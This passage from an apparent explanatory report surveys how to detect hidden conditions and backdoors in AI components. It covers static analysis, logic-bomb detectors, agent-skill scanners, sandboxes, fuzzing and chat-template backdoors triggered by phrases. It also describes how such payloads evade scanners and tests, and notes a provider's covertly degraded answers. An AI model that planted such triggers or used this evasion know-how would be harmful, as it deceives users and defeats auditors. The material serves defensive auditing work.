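Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the idle-session bug when it had access to all the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew which changes contained the bug, and it did not report how many false alarms the model would raise on harmless changes. Anthropic has also promised to have more employees use the public version, test every prompt change on each model and release risky changes gradually.

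### Later cases

There is little public documentation of later cases. On October 27, 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) announced an investigation into degraded performance of one of its models that affected three parts of its API. The initial notice gave no cause, so it isn't evidence of a fault in the software around the model.

Another 2026 case involved a test environment instead of a product. In some cybersecurity evaluations, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but Anthropic found that a wrong setting had connected it to the open internet. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, agreed to investigate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* now calls for testers to verify the isolation settings before every evaluation. The same precaution applies when auditing a component in a sandbox,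 since the sandbox is also software and can have faults.

### Would a deliberate backdoor last as long?

These cases show that conditional behavior can pass review and testing at a major AI company and reach users unnoticed. They provide little evidence about how long a deliberate backdoor would last, because nobody designed these faults to avoid detection. The idle-session bug stayed hidden partly because of an unrelated display change, and the compiler bug partly because of an old workaround, but an attacker would not have to rely on such coincidences.

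A backdoor could also affect far fewer people. Anthropic found its faults because large numbers of users complained. If one affected user in a hundred reports a problem, a fault that affects 10,000 people will produce about 100 reports, while a backdoor aimed at 20 people will probably produce none.

A backdoor could be easier to find than an operator's own change. Reviewers had little reason to distrust a colleague's cost-saving update, which had a legitimate purpose. Code that copies passwords to an unknown server is much harder to explain, and security scanners look for it. But a backdoor that only makes some answers worse would be almost as hard to find as the update.

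How long a change lasts seems to depend more on how visible its effects are than on whether someone intended it. The May 2025 change to Grok's prompt appears to have been deliberate, and it avoided review, yet it lasted only hours because the bot repeated the same strange claims in public. The Claude faults lasted for days or weeks. Their effects were spread across private conversations and looked like ordinary mistakes. This comparison, like the earlier one of attacks, leaves out undiscovered cases.

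The conditions that the companies' own tests missed are more useful evidence for auditors. They include long pauses in a session, the public build instead of the internal one, and different cloud platforms. Auditors can test under all of these conditions without knowing whether they are looking for a bug or a backdoor.

### Disclosed and undisclosed routing

When routing between models is documented, as in Gemini CLI, an auditor can compare the rules with what the system does, and a difference points to either a fault or a hidden change. Anthropic's misrouting in 2025 went undisclosed because the company did not know about it, whereas a relay service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model knows it is doing so.

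In June 2026, Anthropic announced a restriction on requests to help develop frontier language models in the system card for its Claude Fable 5 model, a public report on the model's abilities and safety. According to the original text, quoted by Willison (2026), these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively, whereas a different model would visibly take over for sensitive requests in areas such as cybersecurity and biology.

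The card listed three possible methods: modifying the prompt, which happens entirely in the software around the model; steering vectors, which alter the model's internal calculations as it runs; and a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of weights. Anthropic argued that the restriction would avoid helping people already willing to break its terms of service, which prohibit using Claude to develop competing models.

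Anthropic had published the policy, so this was not a backdoor in the usual sense, but users couldn't tell whether it had affected a particular answer. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Ready (2026) objected that a developer who got bad advice about an AI component couldn't tell whether the cause was a hidden restriction, a confused model or an unsolvable problem. Ready, who trains small models for a travel app, also argued that ordinary companies increasingly do work once done by AI labs, so the restriction might affect more than the 0.03% of developers that he says Anthropic estimated.

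The policy was also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's April account of the Claude Code problems, in which the company had written, "We never intentionally degrade our models". Less than seven weeks later, it announced a safeguard that intentionally degraded them for certain requests. Anthropic could reply that restricting a prohibited use is different from giving customers a worse product, but an auditor who took the April sentence literally would have wrongly ruled out such a safeguard.

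Anthropic changed the policy within two days. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the revision on June 11. According to a fuller copy of the changelog, restricted requests now go to an Opus model instead. Anthropic also states there that these safeguards are now of the same kind as Fable 5's other safeguards, which were visible to users from the start.

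## Can reading the code reveal a hidden condition?

Reading the code can often reveal a hidden condition, because the test that switches a payload on has to be in the program. It is much harder to tell whether the condition is malicious. In research on Android apps and in recent tests of scanners for agent tools, the methods that caught the most malicious code usually also flagged a lot of harmless code.

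### Static analysis of a small plugin

Consider an invented plugin that converts kitchen measurements for an AI assistant. It has four steps:

1. Read an amount and a unit from the request.
2. Read today's date.
3. If the date is later than March 1, 2027, send the word "hello" to an outside web address.
4. Return the converted amount.

Step 3 is harmless, but it is structured like a time bomb. Anyone who tried the plugin before March 2027 would see an ordinary converter.

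An analyzer first parses the plugin, turning its text into a tree that shows how the parts of each statement fit together. It then uses the tree to build a control-flow graph, a map of the orders in which the statements can run. This plugin has two paths, one that runs all four steps and one that skips step 3.

The analyzer then works out what must be true for each step to run. For step 3, the date must be later than March 1, 2027. In a larger program, several paths can lead to the same step, so the analyzer has to combine their conditions and simplify the result. If a step runs when $p$ and $q$ both hold, and also when $q$ holds without $p$, then

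$$(p \wedge q) \vee (\neg p \wedge q) = q,$$

and $p$ makes no difference. Without this simplification, the analyzer would wrongly report that $p$ controls the step.

Next, the analyzer traces data through the program. A source is a place where information enters the program, such as the clock, the request or a password file. A sink is an operation that matters for security, such as sending data or deleting a file. Taint analysis marks every value from a chosen source and follows it through later calculations. In the plugin, the date flows from the clock into the comparison in step 3, while the contents of the request never reach the web address. The analyzer can also use symbolic execution, which treats the date as a symbol for any possible date, so it can describe what the plugin will do in 2027.

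The last step is to judge whether the condition is odd. A measurement converter has no obvious need for the date, and the code compares it with a fixed day that the user did not choose. But trial versions expire on fixed days, and many programs contact a server to check for updates. So even though the analyzer has recovered the exact condition, the code alone doesn't show whether a converter should have it.

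### Why no procedure works for every program

No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever send "hello". Given any program $P$ that sends nothing, we can build a new program that runs $P$ and then sends "hello". The new program sends "hello" if and only if $P$ finishes, so a perfect checker could be used to find out whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

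Computer scientists call such problems undecidable. Samhi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Difuzer*, apply the term to the general problem of detecting logic bombs.

The proof rules out only a checker that gives a correct answer for every program. An analyzer can still be useful if it leaves some programs undecided or makes some mistakes. It can flag every condition that might guard a payload, including some that can never hold, or flag only the conditions it can fully analyze and miss others. An analyzer can check the converter plugin without either compromise because the plugin has only two paths.

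Time is often a more immediate limit. Each independent condition can double the number of paths through the code, so twenty conditions can produce about a million paths. Even if an analyzer found every payload that might run, someone would still have to decide which ones a user would object to.

### TriggerScope's promising results

Much of the research on finding hidden conditions concerns Android, where malicious apps have to get past an app store's checks. *TriggerScope* (Fratantonio, Bianchi and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a navigation app for soldiers that shows the shortest route until a certain date and a longer one afterwards. Such an app needs to read the user's location and contact a server, so its permissions and data flows look normal, and only the date check is strange.

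Their tool therefore concentrates on the condition and gives less weight to the action behind it. It reports a condition $p$ as a trigger if

$$\text{suspicious}(p) \;\wedge\; \exists F:\ \text{sensitive}(F) \wedge \text{controls}(p, F),$$

where $F$ is a piece of code. A condition is suspicious if it holds only in narrow circumstances, for example when it compares the time, the location or a text message with a fixed value. Code is sensitive if it performs an operation on a chosen list, directly or through other functions. Control can also be indirect, as when one condition sets a value that another condition checks later.

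Each step of the analysis removed false alarms. The table shows how many of 9,313 harmless apps the tool flagged after Fratantonio and colleagues added each step.

| Conditions that count | Harmless apps flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any condition on time, location or text messages | 1,386 | 14.88% |
| Only suspicious conditions | 462 | 4.96% |
| Only those that control a sensitive operation | 117 | 1.26% |
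| Only those left after final filters | 35 | 0.38% |

The tool also found a trigger in all 14 malicious apps in the test. A sample this small is statistically compatible with a true detection rate as low as 77%. A team wrote 11 of the apps for the test. The tool handles only triggers based on time, location or text messages.

Some of the 35 false alarms were useful. One app sent the phone's location to anyone who texted it the right words, and another let anyone unlock the phone with a fixed message that its owner had not chosen. Most of the rest flagged legitimate behavior. One app, for example, displayed a greeting when the user reached a particular railway station in Japan. As Fratantonio and colleagues point out, the same kind of check could trigger hidden behavior when a soldier enters a war zone.

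### A replication with many more false alarms

TriggerScope was never released publicly, so Samhi and Bartel (2021) rebuilt it from its published description for *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detection for Android Apps*. They ran their version on 508,122 apps with a limit of one hour each. It analyzed 80% of them, taking 21 seconds per app on average. The time barely depended on an app's size but rose steeply with the number of objects and branches in its code.

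The false-alarm rate was far higher than in the original study. Samhi and Bartel estimate it at 17% to 25%, depending on how many antivirus engines must flag an app before it counts as malicious. They also collected 11,338 harmless apps using the original study's selection method. Their tool flagged 3,099 of these, or 27% of the collection and 42% of the apps it successfully analyzed.

The list of sensitive operations explains part of the problem. It had 12,755 entries, and the one that appeared most often in the alarms just puts text on the screen. When the researchers removed entries at random, they had to cut over 90% of the list to lower the false-alarm rate to about 0.4%. The tool missed 46% of malicious apps with the full list and between 70% and 95% with the shortened one. Looking only at code in the app's own package also lowered the false-alarm rate, to 0.3%, but in some apps this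 ignored more than 93% of the code.

The replication does not prove the original figures wrong, because the original list of harmless apps had been lost and the TriggerScope team could not run its tool on the new collection. In the three malicious apps that the team agreed to share, the rebuilt tool found the same logic bombs, plus one more. The original tool may have used a filter that the paper doesn't mention. But an auditor who follows the published method should not expect the published false-alarm rate.

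Even at the original false-alarm rate of 0.38%, most alarms would be false if malicious items were rare. Suppose 160 of 100,000 agent skills are malicious, the share Liu and colleagues confirmed in their survey. At the 0.38% rate, a scanner that caught all 160 would also raise about 380 false alarms, so only 30% of its alarms would be real. At a rate of 17%, it would raise about 17,000 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real.

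Static analysis works better as a guide for someone who already has a reason to examine a program. Samhi and Bartel used their tool's output to examine 200 apps by hand. When an alarm was real, they used it to find the malicious code in under two minutes on average. An auditor can also use the recovered condition to choose inputs for a sandbox test.

### Looking for unusual conditions

Samhi and colleagues built Difuzer, a tool that identifies suspicious conditions by comparison with ordinary apps instead of by fixed rules. It first uses taint analysis to find conditions that depend on information such as the phone's model, its location, stored data or a server's response. It then calculates nine features of each condition and the code it controls, including the number of sensitive operations and whether the code uses functions that appear nowhere else in the app.

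One feature measures how differently the two branches of a condition behave. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of sensitive operations in the two branches, the difference is

$$D = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

$D$ is 0 if both branches perform the same sensitive operations and 1 if they have none in common. In the converter plugin, one branch contacts a web address and the other performs no sensitive operation, so $D = 1$. A statistical model trained on 10,000 conditions from harmless apps combines the nine features and flags conditions that fall outside the normal range.

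Samhi and colleagues tested Difuzer on 10,000 malicious apps. With code from shared libraries excluded, its last step reduced the average number of conditions to inspect from 14.6 to 0.24 per app.

Difuzer's headline precision of 99.02% means that 101 of the 102 flagged apps the researchers checked by hand contained a suspicious hidden operation. Only 30 of the 102 contained a logic bomb, so the precision for logic bombs was about 30%, even though antivirus engines had already flagged every app in the test. Difuzer also flagged 3.5% of harmless apps and 3.4% of malicious ones, so an alarm by itself is no evidence that an app is malicious.

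Difuzer still did better than a rebuilt version of TriggerScope, which found two of the 30 logic bombs in the 102 apps and raised 35 false alarms. The researchers also checked a second set of 102 apps, all flagged by TriggerScope, and found logic bombs behind its alarms in five of them. Difuzer missed the logic bombs in three of those five apps but found five logic bombs in other apps from the same set.

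These comparisons don't show what share of all logic bombs either tool finds, because nobody knows how many the apps contain. According to *TriggerZoo* (2022), rigorous assessment is impossible without known correct answers. The paper presents a collection of apps with planted logic bombs, which solves that problem, but planted bombs may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

*Improving Logic Bomb Identification in Android Apps via Context-Aware Anomaly Detection*, by Alecci, Samhi and colleagues, describes a later version of Difuzer that takes an app's purpose into account by grouping similar apps and training a separate model on each group. A navigation app, unlike a calculator, has a good reason to read the user's location. The new version found a logic bomb in a simple bubble-shooting game that tried to identify the nearest cell tower. The share of flagged cases that were logic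 bombs rose from 29.7% to 58.8%, though Alecci and colleagues still call the problem unsolved.

The same idea could work for AI plugins, which usually come with a description of their purpose. But the Android detection rates don't apply to them. TriggerScope doesn't cover phrases in a user's request or library versions, either of which might trigger a payload in an AI system.

### Scanners for agent tools

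*MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested six scanners on tools for AI agents. The collection included 1,300 standalone malicious tools, 100 for each of 13 harmful behaviors, such as stealing credentials, deleting files or wasting computing power. Another 5,727 were real tools to which the researchers had added one of these behaviors. They measured false alarms on 4,846 harmless tools from 1,147 code repositories.

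VirusTotal passes a file to many antivirus engines, and Hu and colleagues counted the file as flagged if any engine raised an alarm. Bandit and Semgrep search source code for risky patterns. The scanners from Tencent, Cisco and AntGroup use a language model to examine a tool's code and description. The table combines the researchers' results for each behavior and type of tool.

| Scanner | Standalone malicious tools flagged | Altered real tools flagged | Harmless repositories flagged |
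|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Bandit | 59% | 86% | 63% |
| Semgrep | 1% | 43% | 17% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 41% | 37% | 38% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 30% | 37% | 0.6% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 15% | 37% | 36% |
| At least one of the six | 74% | 92% | 66% |

VirusTotal raised no false alarms, but it missed all of the standalone tools and all but four of the 1,300 altered tools in its sample. Antivirus engines mainly recognize known malicious patterns, and these tools were new. A clean result from VirusTotal is therefore very weak evidence that a new plugin is safe.

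Bandit caught the most malicious tools of any single scanner, but it also flagged 63% of the harmless repositories. It caught more altered tools than standalone ones partly because it would have flagged many of the real tools unaltered. The scanners from Tencent and AntGroup flagged altered tools about as often as harmless repositories, so their alarms were almost no help in identifying which real tools contained a payload.

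Cisco's scanner wrongly flagged only seven of the 1,147 harmless repositories, so its alarms deserve attention. Its recall, the share of malicious items it flagged, depended heavily on the behavior. It caught 99% of the standalone tools that misused credentials and 95% of those that sent the user's prompt to a remote server. For six other behaviors, including encrypting files and inserting false database records, it caught none, so a clean result is little evidence that those behaviors are absent.

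Cisco raised few false alarms, but if its rates held for the 100,000 skills in the earlier example, it would raise about 600 false alarms and find roughly 50 of the 160 malicious skills.

Hu and colleagues also report each scanner's accuracy, the share of all items it classified correctly. Combining all six scanners gave the highest accuracy, 81%. But 86% of the items in the collection were malicious, so a scanner that flagged everything would have scored 86%. Accuracy on this collection is a poor guide to how well a scanner would do on a real registry, where nearly everything is harmless.

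The false alarms do appear to be scanner errors. Two of the researchers inspected 200 harmless tools that at least one scanner had flagged and found no explicit malicious behavior. Some of the correct detections are harder to interpret. Semgrep missed 99 of the 100 standalone tools that encrypted files but flagged over 99% of the real tools with the same behavior added. The surrounding code or the way the researchers inserted the payload may have caused this difference, so Semgrep might perform differently on payloads inserted in another way.

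Hu and colleagues placed each of these payloads where it would run whenever an agent called the tool, so their results don't measure how well the scanners find hidden conditions. A scanner that searches for risky lines might do about as well with conditional payloads, because the risky line is still in the file. The test also doesn't show whether a language model would find an odd condition suspicious or accept it as a reason for the behavior.

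Hu and colleagues recommend checking whether a tool's code matches its description, much as Alecci and colleagues compare an app with others of its kind. Detecting many of the missed behaviors requires this sort of judgment. For example, a database tool has to insert records, but a measurement converter has no reason to.

### Auditing a chat template

A chat template is easier to audit than most apps because it is short and the original publisher's version is often available for comparison. Fogel and colleagues altered templates so that models gave wrong answers when a trigger phrase appeared. But they write that "static code analysis cannot detect" such a backdoor, arguing that the template contains no unsafe operation and does harm only through the meaning of the text it inserts.

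That claim is too strong if static analysis means any examination of code without running it, because both checks the paper proposes do that. It is reasonable if it refers only to scanners that look for dangerous operations, like the ones on Hugging Face that missed these templates.

#### Comparison with the original

The first check is to compare the template in a downloaded model with the one in the original publisher's repository. Fogel and colleagues released a program that extracts the downloaded template, compares short digital fingerprints of the two, and, if they differ, lists every added or removed line. The list includes any added condition, so the auditor doesn't have to guess the trigger phrase.

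The comparison also reveals backdoors in which the model itself checks the condition, like those of Wang and colleagues, because the added instruction would appear as an extra line.

The main difficulty is that people often have good reasons to change a template. Organizations add their own instructions, adjust the markers between messages or insert safety rules. Fogel and colleagues conclude that these legitimate changes would cause too many false alarms for comparing templates to be practical at scale.

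This is a bigger problem for a platform than for a company that uses a few models. A company can read the handful of changed lines in each template and approve them once. The work may be manageable even for a platform, because many files on Hugging Face share the same 3,130 templates. If each template took ten minutes, one person could read them all in about 520 hours, or 13 working weeks. New templates would need review as they appeared, and a tired reviewer could miss a subtle sentence.

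The comparison also fails if the publisher's own template is malicious, because the two copies will match. The template in the model file may also not be the one in use. In their shopping demonstration, Fogel and colleagues loaded the altered template from a separate file, so a check of the model file alone would have missed it. An auditor should also check the settings of the program that runs the model.

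#### Scanning for suspicious structure

The second check doesn't need an original template for comparison. It looks for a template that goes through the messages, tests the user's text against a fixed phrase, and then adds text to the system section. Each of these steps is common in harmless templates, but the combination is unusual, especially if the added text contains orders, a web address or an instruction to hide something.

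Fogel and colleagues say that such a scan would have flagged both altered model files they examined for this purpose. This is weak evidence, because they designed the scan with their own backdoor in mind. They give no false-alarm rate for harmless templates. They also acknowledge that an attacker who expected the scan could write the condition differently. The scan would also miss the templates of Wang and colleagues, because it looks for a test of the user's text, and they contain no such test.

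When a trustworthy original exists, comparing the template with it is the stronger check, because any change produces a difference. The structural scan is more useful for sorting many templates that have no clear original. Either way, a person still has to read the inserted text, because a safety rule and a malicious instruction can have the same structure and differ only in wording.

### Services with no code to read

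An auditor can't do static analysis without the code. Hu and colleagues note that some agent tools are available only as remote services. The auditor can read such a tool's name, its description and the format of its inputs and outputs, but not the program that handles a request. A remote MCP server could contain the date check from the converter plugin with no trace of it on the user's machine.

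Sometimes part of a hidden condition is still visible in the code. Fratantonio and colleagues consider an app that queries a web server to determine whether to activate its payload. The app still has to check the server's response before it acts, and an analyzer could find that check without being able to determine what the response depends on. But if the payload also runs on the server, for example if the server copies a message that the agent sends through it, the local code contains neither the condition nor the payload.

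## Can running the code reveal a hidden condition?

Running a component can reveal a hidden payload only if the trigger occurs during the test. The tester then sees the payload act, which is strong evidence. Otherwise the component looks harmless, so ordinary test runs are likely to miss a rare trigger. Testers can do much better by deliberately searching for one.

### What a sandbox records

Automated malware analysis typically runs an unknown program in a sandbox and records its behavior, according to *Identifying Dormant Functionality in Malware Programs* by Milani Comparetti, Salvaneschi and colleagues. To open a file, start another program or contact a server, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the operating system. A log of these calls shows how the program affected the machine, even if nobody can read the program's code.

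Liu and colleagues logged system calls, network traffic and file access in the survey that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. They also used decoy credentials, which were fake keys that gave no access to anything. A harmless tool may look for a key, but it has no good reason to send one to an undocumented address. They also watched for hidden code that a skill decoded as it ran and for unexpected use of administrator rights.

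Such warning signs still need interpretation, since reviewers judged only 21% of the skills that showed one to be malicious.

A dormant payload produces no system calls to log because its instructions never run. For example, the measurement converter from the discussion of static analysis contacts an outside address only after March 1, 2027. In a sandbox with the clock set to December 2026, it reads the date, skips that step and returns the converted amount. The log might show that the converter read the clock, but many harmless programs do that. If the tester sets the clock to April 2027 and repeats the request, the connection appears in the log.

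Some payloads are hard to see even when they run. An altered chat template can add a sentence to a prompt without opening a file or using the network, so the tester has to save and examine the text it produces. With a remote MCP server, a tester can send requests and record the replies, which is more than static analysis allows. But the server runs on someone else's machine, so the tester can't inspect or control its clock, files or other connections.

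### The chance of meeting a trigger

Suppose each test has the same probability $p$ of meeting the trigger, and the tests are independent. One test misses it with probability $1-p$, and all $n$ tests miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of meeting it at least once is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For a trigger that occurs in one test out of 100,000, this gives:

| Number of tests | Chance of meeting the trigger |
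|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 95% |

When $p$ is small, a 95% chance of triggering the condition at least once takes about $3/p$ tests. At 60 seconds per test, the time limit Liu and colleagues used, 300,000 tests of a single skill would take 208 days on one machine. Smaller components are much faster to test. If a chat template runs in a millisecond, 300,000 tests take five minutes, so it makes sense to test the template separately instead of running the whole agent.

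Real tests are often not independent. Suppose a payload needs both a phrase that appears in one message out of 1,000 and a date condition that holds on one day out of 100. A random message on a random day again has a 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering it. A tester who spreads 10,000 messages evenly over a long period has at least the 9.5% chance in the table of triggering the payload. Sending them all on one randomly chosen day lowers that chance to about 1%, because the messages will almost certainly include the phrase but the date condition has only a 1% chance of holding that day.

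Some attacks also need more than one session. Liu and colleagues reviewed 413 unconfirmed skills by hand and classed 1.9% of them, about eight, as attacks that their tests had missed for this reason. Repeating a single-session test would not have exposed them.

The formula also assumes that the tester recognizes the payload whenever it runs. If monitoring catches it only half the time, the effective probability is $p/2$ and the tester needs twice as many tests.

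By the same calculation, if 10,000 independent tests find nothing, the tester can be 95% confident that $p$ is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a service with a million requests a day could still set off the payload 300 times a day.

Even this limit applies only to the mix of conditions the tests came from. If every test runs on Linux, a trigger that requires a Mac will never fire in the tests but may fire for perhaps one in three users. More tests on Linux would not reduce that uncertainty. A useful report of a clean result therefore lists the operating systems, dates, accounts, installed software and kinds of requests that the tests covered.

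### Varying the environment

The simplest way to look for behavior that ordinary runs don't trigger is to change the environment the code runs in. A tester can move the clock forward, switch operating systems, change the agent's permissions or install other software. Components also need testing inside realistic projects, because they can look harmless when tested alone, as the DevGating packages described by The Hacker News did.

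Ten settings with two options each give 1,024 possible environments. Six well-chosen environments are enough to include every combination of options for any two settings, so they cover any trigger that depends on only one or two of the ten. They may miss a trigger that requires particular options for three settings, or one that depends on something the tester didn't vary.

### Exploring branches that did not run

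A tester can also use a program's own code to choose what to try next. Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues worked on automating this in *Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware* (2008) and knew of no earlier work that had done so. By their account, analysts at the time ran the malware, often saw nothing, guessed which input or setting to change, and tried again until something happened or they gave up.

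Random guesses rarely help. One of their examples attacks only at a particular minute on a particular day, so a randomly chosen minute of the year has a 1 in 525,600 chance of being the right one. Their tool, MineSweeper, calculates the time from the program's own comparisons:

1. The analyst chooses a type of input that might matter, such as the clock. The tool can suggest candidates.
2. The tool runs the program with a symbol in place of the clock's value, and computes everything that doesn't depend on the clock in the ordinary way.
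3. At each branch that depends on the clock, it writes down what would have to be true for the program to go each way.
4. A solver, which is software that finds values satisfying a formula, looks for a time that leads to the branch.
5. The tool runs the program again with that time and records what happens.

Brumley and colleagues tested MineSweeper on four known programs.

| Program | What the trigger depended on | Branches that depended on it | Time |
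|---|---|---|---|
| MyDoom, an email worm | Date and time | 11 | 28 minutes |
| NetSky, an email worm | Date and hour | 6 | 9 minutes |
| Perfect Keylogger, which records typing | Title of the open window | 2 | 2 minutes |
| TFN, an attack tool | Network messages | 14 | 21 minutes |

For the two worms and the keylogger, the researchers verified that the tool had found all the known triggered behavior. The analysis was fast because very little of each program depended on the trigger, so at most about 5 instructions in 100,000 had to be executed symbolically.

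These results show that the method can work, but not how often it would find an unknown trigger. MineSweeper also needed some human help to get the keylogger result. It made very slow progress through a standard text-search function until the researchers gave it a short description of what the function does.

Sometimes the solver can't find a matching input, for example when the program compares a scrambled version of the input with a stored value. The tool could then force the program down the branch, and the analyst might see the payload without learning what triggers it. This fails if the payload is encrypted and the trigger supplies the key.

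The method suits plugins, templates and orchestration code. It is much less useful for conditions in a retriever's weights or a skill's plain-English instructions, because these have no code branches to explore.

### Generating inputs and comparing reactions

ROSA, the backdoor-finding tool from Kokkonis and colleagues, searches for triggers by fuzzing, which means generating many inputs automatically. Its fuzzer repeatedly alters earlier inputs and keeps the altered versions that reach new parts of the program. Because each test builds on earlier ones, the search can be much faster than the formula for independent tests suggests.

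Suppose the trigger is one particular four-byte value out of about 4.3 billion. If the fuzzer can detect when the first byte is right, it can keep that byte and move on to the next, so it needs at most 256 guesses per byte, or 1,024 in total. Modern fuzzers can do this by splitting the four-byte comparison into single-byte comparisons.

ROSA also needs a way to recognize a backdoor, because a well-made one doesn't crash the program. During the first minute, ROSA collects examples of normal behavior. For each later input, it finds a similar example and compares the system calls. All wrong passwords, for instance, should lead to an error message. If one starts a command instead, ROSA reports it for a person to check.

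Kokkonis and colleagues tested ROSA on 17 backdoors. Seven were authentic, and a researcher who had not worked on ROSA planted most of the others. ROSA found the backdoor in 156 of 180 eight-hour runs, after an hour and a half on average. The comparison recognized the backdoor whenever the fuzzer generated the trigger, but in the other 24 runs the fuzzer never did.

A backdoor in a Belkin router accounted for 13 of the failures. All ten runs with standard starting inputs missed it, but seven of ten found it when the researchers started from simple requests aimed at the part of the program that reads web addresses. Knowing where a trigger is likely to be can therefore make it much easier to find.

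A person had to check about seven reports per run, which took roughly two minutes each. STRINGER, an older static tool, was far faster but found only four of the 17 backdoors and left an average of 308 pieces of text to check.

The researchers excluded the xz backdoor because its trigger requires a private key, which a fuzzer could not realistically guess. ROSA would also need changes to test many AI components. A chat template may make the same system calls whether or not it adds a hidden instruction, so a version of ROSA for templates would have to compare the text they produce.

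### Comparing with a trusted version

If the auditor has a trusted copy of a component, that copy is usually the best baseline for comparison. The auditor runs both versions on the same inputs, with the same clock and files, and looks for any difference in output. This can reveal payloads that no general monitor would flag, such as one added sentence in a prompt or one odd article in a list of search results.

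But a trusted copy only makes the payload easier to recognize, not the trigger more likely to occur. If the altered version produces the same outputs until it is triggered, 10,000 tests have about a 90% chance of missing a trigger that occurs once in 100,000 tests. The auditor should also compare speed and memory use, since a dormant backdoor may do extra work, as the xz backdoor did at each login.

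A previous release can serve as the trusted copy, but ordinary updates change behavior too, so a person has to decide which differences have a good explanation.

### Sandboxes and other scanners for AI add-ons

Tests on AI add-ons generally favor sandboxes over static tools, but few of those tests involve dormant payloads. *Trust Me, Import This* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, May 2026) reports how eight tools performed on five variants of a malicious skill. Two static tools missed all five, and a third rated them low risk. Of the four auditors that use language models or agents, one caught all five and the other three caught none. The only sandbox, a commercial product called SandyClaw, flagged all five.

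These skills acted during ordinary programming tasks, so the sandbox didn't have to find a rare trigger. The variants shared one basic design, so they are weaker evidence than five unrelated attacks would be. SandyClaw also uses a language model, and the comparison doesn't show how much the model contributed.

Sandboxing also did better than static analysis in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026). Sandboxing detected all nine of the deliberately vulnerable MCP servers tested, while static analysis detected only two. The seven that static analysis missed were all written in JavaScript, which the tool could not properly parse. Sandboxes have a practical advantage because they can record a program's behavior in any language, but a better parser might have closed much of the gap.

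Static scanners also missed many attacks in *AgentTrap* (2026), a set of tests for malicious skills. The best outside scanner flagged 50 of 91 malicious tasks, and VirusTotal flagged none.

Scanner rankings depend heavily on the test collection. On the full benchmark by Guo and colleagues, VirusTotal wrongly flagged only 4 of 4,000 harmless skills but caught 21.6% of the malicious ones. But it ranked among the best scanners on the subset of skills collected from real attacks. The full benchmark also favors sandboxes, because it includes generated malicious skills only if they showed their harmful behavior in a sandbox.

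### Combining runtime and static evidence

Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, measured how much each kind of evidence adds. Their system first applies static rules to a skill. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 then tries the skill in a sandbox for up to 300 seconds, while monitors record system calls, network traffic and file changes. Other language models weigh the evidence and decide whether the skill is malicious.

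The researchers developed the system on 560 skills and tested it on another 140, of which 80 were malicious and 60 harmless. They scored it with F1, which here combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

A perfect detector would score 1. The table shows the results when the same deciding models received different evidence.

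| Evidence | Malicious skills caught, of 80 | Harmless skills flagged, of 60 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill's contents only | 54 | 21 | 0.70 |
| Contents and static findings | 28 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Contents and runtime evidence | 63 | 5 | 0.85 |
| Contents, static findings and runtime evidence | 68 | 5 | 0.89 |

Runtime evidence helped most, catching more malicious skills and preventing false alarms. With static findings alone, the models labeled far too few skills malicious. Adding static findings to the runtime evidence led to five more correct detections and no additional false alarms.

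Some of the runtime evidence came from the agent's explanations of steps it skipped, rather than from observed behavior. For safety, the researchers told the agent to skip dangerous steps and record why. If a skill contained an instruction to send away a password, the agent's refusal could count as evidence, provided the instruction really came from the skill. This could expose some dormant payloads, since the agent might report a harmful instruction even if the condition for following it didn't hold.

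It also makes the improvement from 0.70 to 0.85 harder to interpret. Part of the gain may have come from having another capable model read the skill rather than from running it. A test in which Claude Opus 4.8 read each skill without using it would help separate the two effects, but the study doesn't include one.

The full system and Cisco's scanner with its language model turned on each caught 68 malicious skills, but Cisco's scanner also flagged 40 of the 60 harmless ones. Truong-Le and colleagues caution that this comparison doesn't show that their design is better, because the two systems used models of very different sizes.

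One false alarm involved a research tool that needed an access key and prompted users to install software from its vendor. The sandbox score was below the threshold for malware, and one finding was that the installation command was harmless. The deciding model still classified the tool as malicious and gave it a risk score of 92 out of 100.

The study probably provides little evidence about rare triggers, because each skill was run in the sandbox only once and half of the malicious skills in the overall collection came from Guo and colleagues' benchmark, which is biased toward skills that act in a sandbox. Truong-Le and colleagues themselves warn that a run without malicious behavior does not prove a skill harmless.

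### False alarms across a whole registry

More than half of the skills in that test were malicious, whereas in a real registry nearly all are harmless. As an illustration, suppose the full system kept the same error rates on the 98,380 skills in Liu and colleagues' survey, and that the 157 confirmed cases were the only malicious ones. The expected numbers of true and false alarms would be

$$157 \times \frac{68}{80} \approx 133 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 98{,}223 \times \frac{5}{60} \approx 8{,}185.$$

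Only about 1.6% of the alarms would be real, compared with 93% in the test. At ten minutes per alarm, one person would need about 35 working weeks to check them all.

This calculation is only an illustration, because the error rates on a real registry could be quite different. Five false alarms among 60 harmless skills are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 18%. At 3%, about 5% of the alarms would be real, and at 18%, about 0.7% would be. The registry probably also contained more than 157 malicious skills. With ten times as many and the same error rates, about 14% of the alarms would be real. But many of the additional skills might be dormant, and the system would probably catch a smaller share of those.

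For half of the alarms in the original example to be real, the system could flag only about one in 740 harmless skills. A test with 60 harmless skills is far too small to establish such a low rate, because even if it produced no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 5%.

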